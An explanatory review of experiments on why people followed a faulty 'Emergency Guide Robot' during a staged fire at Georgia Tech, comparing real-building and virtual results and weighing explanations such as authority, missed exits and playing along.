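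A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot led some participants into the wrong room and circled twice before going on to the conference room. Once a participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door to find smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway, marked with exit signs, where the participant had come in.

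Robinette said of the result, "We absolutely didn't expect this." He told Larson, in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*, that most robotics researchers the team had talked to did not expect people to trust a robot right away, even if it had made no mistake.

All 26 participants who left the conference room and met the robot followed it, but 30 people had started the main study. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the team excluded two for unrelated reasons and that two others stayed in the room.

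The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory trials with more obvious failures. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and a researcher apologised and announced that "the robot is broken again," according to a 2018 column by two of the team in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Computerworld reports that all five people who saw the robot break down still followed it.

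During the emergency, the robot pointed six other participants to a dark room with a couch partly blocking the door. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Wagner and colleagues report that, across all the trials, 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had failed, and all 13 people whose robot had not failed followed it. The two exceptions must be the two who left in the dark-room trial. The 27 include people who only stood by the robot, which would not have saved them in a real fire.

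### The same story on a screen

The virtual office experiment used almost the same scenario, but only 24% of people followed the robot after a detour if it gave no message. In the real building, all 13 people who had been led on a detour followed it.

Chance is a very poor explanation for this. If 24% were also the true rate in the building, the probability that all 13 people would follow the robot would be about one in 100 million. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 13 has a lower limit of about 75%. Even if the two people who stayed in the conference room had both seen the robot fail, the result would be 13 of 15, with a lower limit of about 60%.

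The same interval, based on only 13 people, means the mistake could have deterred up to a quarter of people from following the robot without this experiment detecting it. People were also more likely to follow the robot after good guidance in the building (100%) than in the virtual office (71%), so something about the building made them more willing to follow in general. That may have hidden some of the mistake's effect.

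Many things differed between the two experiments:

| | Virtual office | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | On a screen | In the hallway |
| Signs of a fire | A message about an alarm | Smoke and a sounding alarm |
| Time limit | A visible 30-second countdown | No countdown |
| Instructions for leaving | Any route is allowed | None, because the alarm was a surprise |
| Alternative to the robot | A clearly visible sign to another exit, or the way in | The marked doorway they had come in by |
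| Participants | People recruited online | Mostly college students |

If a reason for following the robot applied equally online, it can't explain why people behaved differently in the real building.

### Presence and authority

People seem to comply more with a robot that is in the room. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Bainbridge and colleagues in which participants threw books in the trash when a physically present robot told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video.

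In another experiment, by Salem and colleagues, a robot in a home asked people to do odd things, such as pour orange juice on a plant. Of 40 people, 27 poured the juice, according to *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022). People noticed when the robot malfunctioned but complied about as often as when it worked properly. The people in the building also followed a robot that had just failed, though those in the home risked very little by complying.

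People don't always follow a robot that is physically present, though. Wagner describes an evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, compared the two settings directly. Fourteen people guarded computer servers in real campus buildings and 14 did so in an on-screen replica, all with the help of patrolling TurtleBots. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few people, only a large difference would have shown up.

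In interviews, people in the real buildings were more cautious than those in the virtual version. The robots' physical presence reassured them somewhat, but they liked to check things themselves, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras." People in the virtual version based their trust on whether the robots' alerts had been accurate. If evacuees do the same, a robot's mistake would matter more in a virtual evacuation, where people have little besides its record to judge it by. This is speculative, because the study used a security task with no evacuation.

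The Georgia Tech account suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, which fits the reasons participants gave. Some told the researchers that they trusted the robot because of its emergency sign. According to the 2018 column, most said that it knew more than they did or that nobody would or could program it to mislead people. But in the virtual office, three quarters of the people who had been on the detour ignored a similar robot, which apparently had emergency signs too. Nobody in Salem's experiment gave the robot's authority as a reason for complying.

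People can also defer to a robot without trusting it. Booth and colleagues had a robot ask to be let into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people suspected it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

An attentive manner may also make up for a robot's mistakes. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), Manor, Cohen and colleagues had 80 students and a robotic dog take turns searching for cubes that held the key to a code. In some groups the dog followed the student around and reacted to each find, with a "happy dance" for a useful cube. Bad searching substantially lowered the trust students reported in an inattentive dog, but made little difference when the dog was attentive. The robot waiting outside the conference room may have seemed similarly attentive, but the virtual one also reappeared and pointed, so attentiveness is unlikely to explain why the two experiments' results differed.

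### Did people see another way out?

In surveys after the building experiment, many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third noticed the doorway. Overlooking the exit fits the comparison with the virtual office much better than authority does. Online, people knew they could leave by any route, and most who didn't follow the robot took the marked exit.

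Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress narrowed people's attention. Earlier research had found that people in emergencies become passive and accept directions, and adrenaline might make them fix on the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot was pointing to. But participants who found the emergency unrealistic also followed the robot, though they presumably had less adrenaline.

People can miss an exit even when there is no emergency. Washburn and colleagues had students follow a package delivery robot through a university library, where it stopped next to an emergency exit door. The door was noticed by 6 of 14 individuals or small groups when the robot only made sounds, and by none of 6 when it spoke. The researchers conclude that people notice less around them when a robot is more engaging, although with so few observations the difference could be chance (p of about 0.11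 by this reference's calculation). Ordinary inattention could therefore have been enough to make people in Robinette's building miss an exit.

Still, the participants had walked in through that doorway a few minutes earlier, so they knew about it even if they missed the sign. Evacuees often prefer a familiar entrance even when an emergency exit is nearer. The robot seems to have overcome that preference, which makes the result more surprising.

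Participants may have followed the robot partly because smoke filled the hallway they had come in through. As Gizmodo's report points out, they might have assumed the robot was sending them away from the fire. That would be reasonable, since a robot that has trouble finding a conference room might still have a working connection to the building's fire alarms.

Wagner and colleagues considered whether people saw the detour as irrelevant to the evacuation, but objected that most had recognised the mistake. But someone can notice a mistake without thinking it matters for the next task. The dark-room trial also suggests that people gave more weight to what the robot did during the emergency. According to the 2016 paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, errors at that stage were "the only method we found" to keep people from following the robot.

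In the online experiments, a similar detour did discourage most people from following the robot. They saw only a message about an alarm, with no smoke to suggest that the way they had come in was dangerous.

### Playing along

Some participants explained away the danger as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel they were in immediate danger, so following a bad guide would not have seemed risky to either group.

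Most online participants abandoned the robot, although they were in no danger either. They were playing a game with a clear penalty for being slow, whereas in the building a wrong choice mattered only to people who believed the fire was real.

The researchers also suggested that participants may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the study. They had already followed it once at the researchers' request, and nobody had told them to stop. Washburn and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In the experiment they cite, housewives who had answered a telephone survey were later twice as likely to let a team of men into their homes to go through their household products.

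The two people who stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them look more like participants awaiting instructions than people escaping a fire. But this kind of obedience has limits. In the library, another version of the delivery route ended at an emergency door with an alarm, and nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute. When the robot nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning. This is a weak test of obedience, because the robot never clearly asked anyone to open the door.

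*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that could help distinguish whether people follow a robot because they rely on it or because they are obeying the experiment. Participants wear a headset and special shoes that let them walk through simulated university buildings. The robot tells them they may leave by any exit and has them lead the way out of one building by an exit they choose. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire breaks out or a gunman appears, and the robot leads people away from clearly marked exits.

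*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a later paper on the system by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, adds a period of free exploration so that participants know they can leave the robot. It also adds a comparison group whose robot powers down when the shooting starts. The building experiment had no such group, so it can't show what people would have done without the robot. The system also records where people look and how tightly they grip the controls, which could help test whether stress keeps them from seeing exit signs.

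Holbrook and colleagues give no figures, but they report that participants take the shooting seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments. If the result holds up, playing along would be a weaker explanation, because these participants have already practised leaving without the robot's guidance.

### Was it trust?

People who did not realise they had a choice were not trusting the robot, by the definition Robinette's team used. Wagner and colleagues concede that whether trust was involved at all is "open to debate."

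When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% of participants indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think people inferred their trust afterwards from the fact that they had followed the robot.

In the maze experiments, the team checked for this kind of problem by correlating people's choices with their reported trust. They couldn't do this in the main building study because everyone followed the robot, which makes the formula for the correlation coefficient φ divide by zero.

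The word "overtrust" in the paper's title is questionable for a similar reason. The 2018 column defines overtrust as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating either the possible loss or the chance that the robot will make a mistake. A participant who correctly guessed that the smoke was harmless had not misunderstood the risk. The two people who squeezed past a couch into a dark room are more convincing examples of overtrust, unless they had also guessed that the smoke was harmless.

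### Later evacuations

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*. They set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit. Overall, 95.28% followed. (That percentage fits 101 of 106 people, so the researchers apparently did not count everyone.)

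*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same team, describes one part of this work in more detail. Participants received $50 and read an article in a cubicle, and the alarm went off four minutes after they sat down. Both exits had signs, and a researcher drove the robot remotely. Twelve of 14 people followed it. The paper mentions alarms but no smoke, so people seem willing to follow a physical robot even without smoke in the hallway.

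But the robot in this condition had not made a mistake beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether people overlook mistakes. The evidence that they do in a real building still comes mainly from the 29 people in the 2016 experiment whose robot failed.

Such experiments are hard to run because, as Wagner explains, the emergency has to convince people without endangering them, and the experiment has to satisfy an ethics board. Word also spreads quickly on a campus, so researchers need to finish within a few days and nights. Wagner writes that his lab's attempts to confirm simulation findings with physical experiments have had "mixed results."

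Simulations don't always agree with each other either. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, a virtual experiment from 2019, Nayyar and Wagner compared a robot that led people all the way to an exit with robots that stayed put and directed people from one to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. Wagner's review gives the share who followed:

| | One robot led the way | Robots directed people in turn |
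|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd | Less than 12% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, a mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot that led the way by only 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the 2015 virtual office. Part of the gap between 24% and 100% may therefore come from details of the 2015 simulation rather than from the use of a simulation.

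The crowd had a larger effect than the robot's mistake. In the 2016 building experiment, participants saw no crowd heading for another exit when they met the robot. In an occupied building, other evacuees might draw people away from a robot they would have followed if they were alone.
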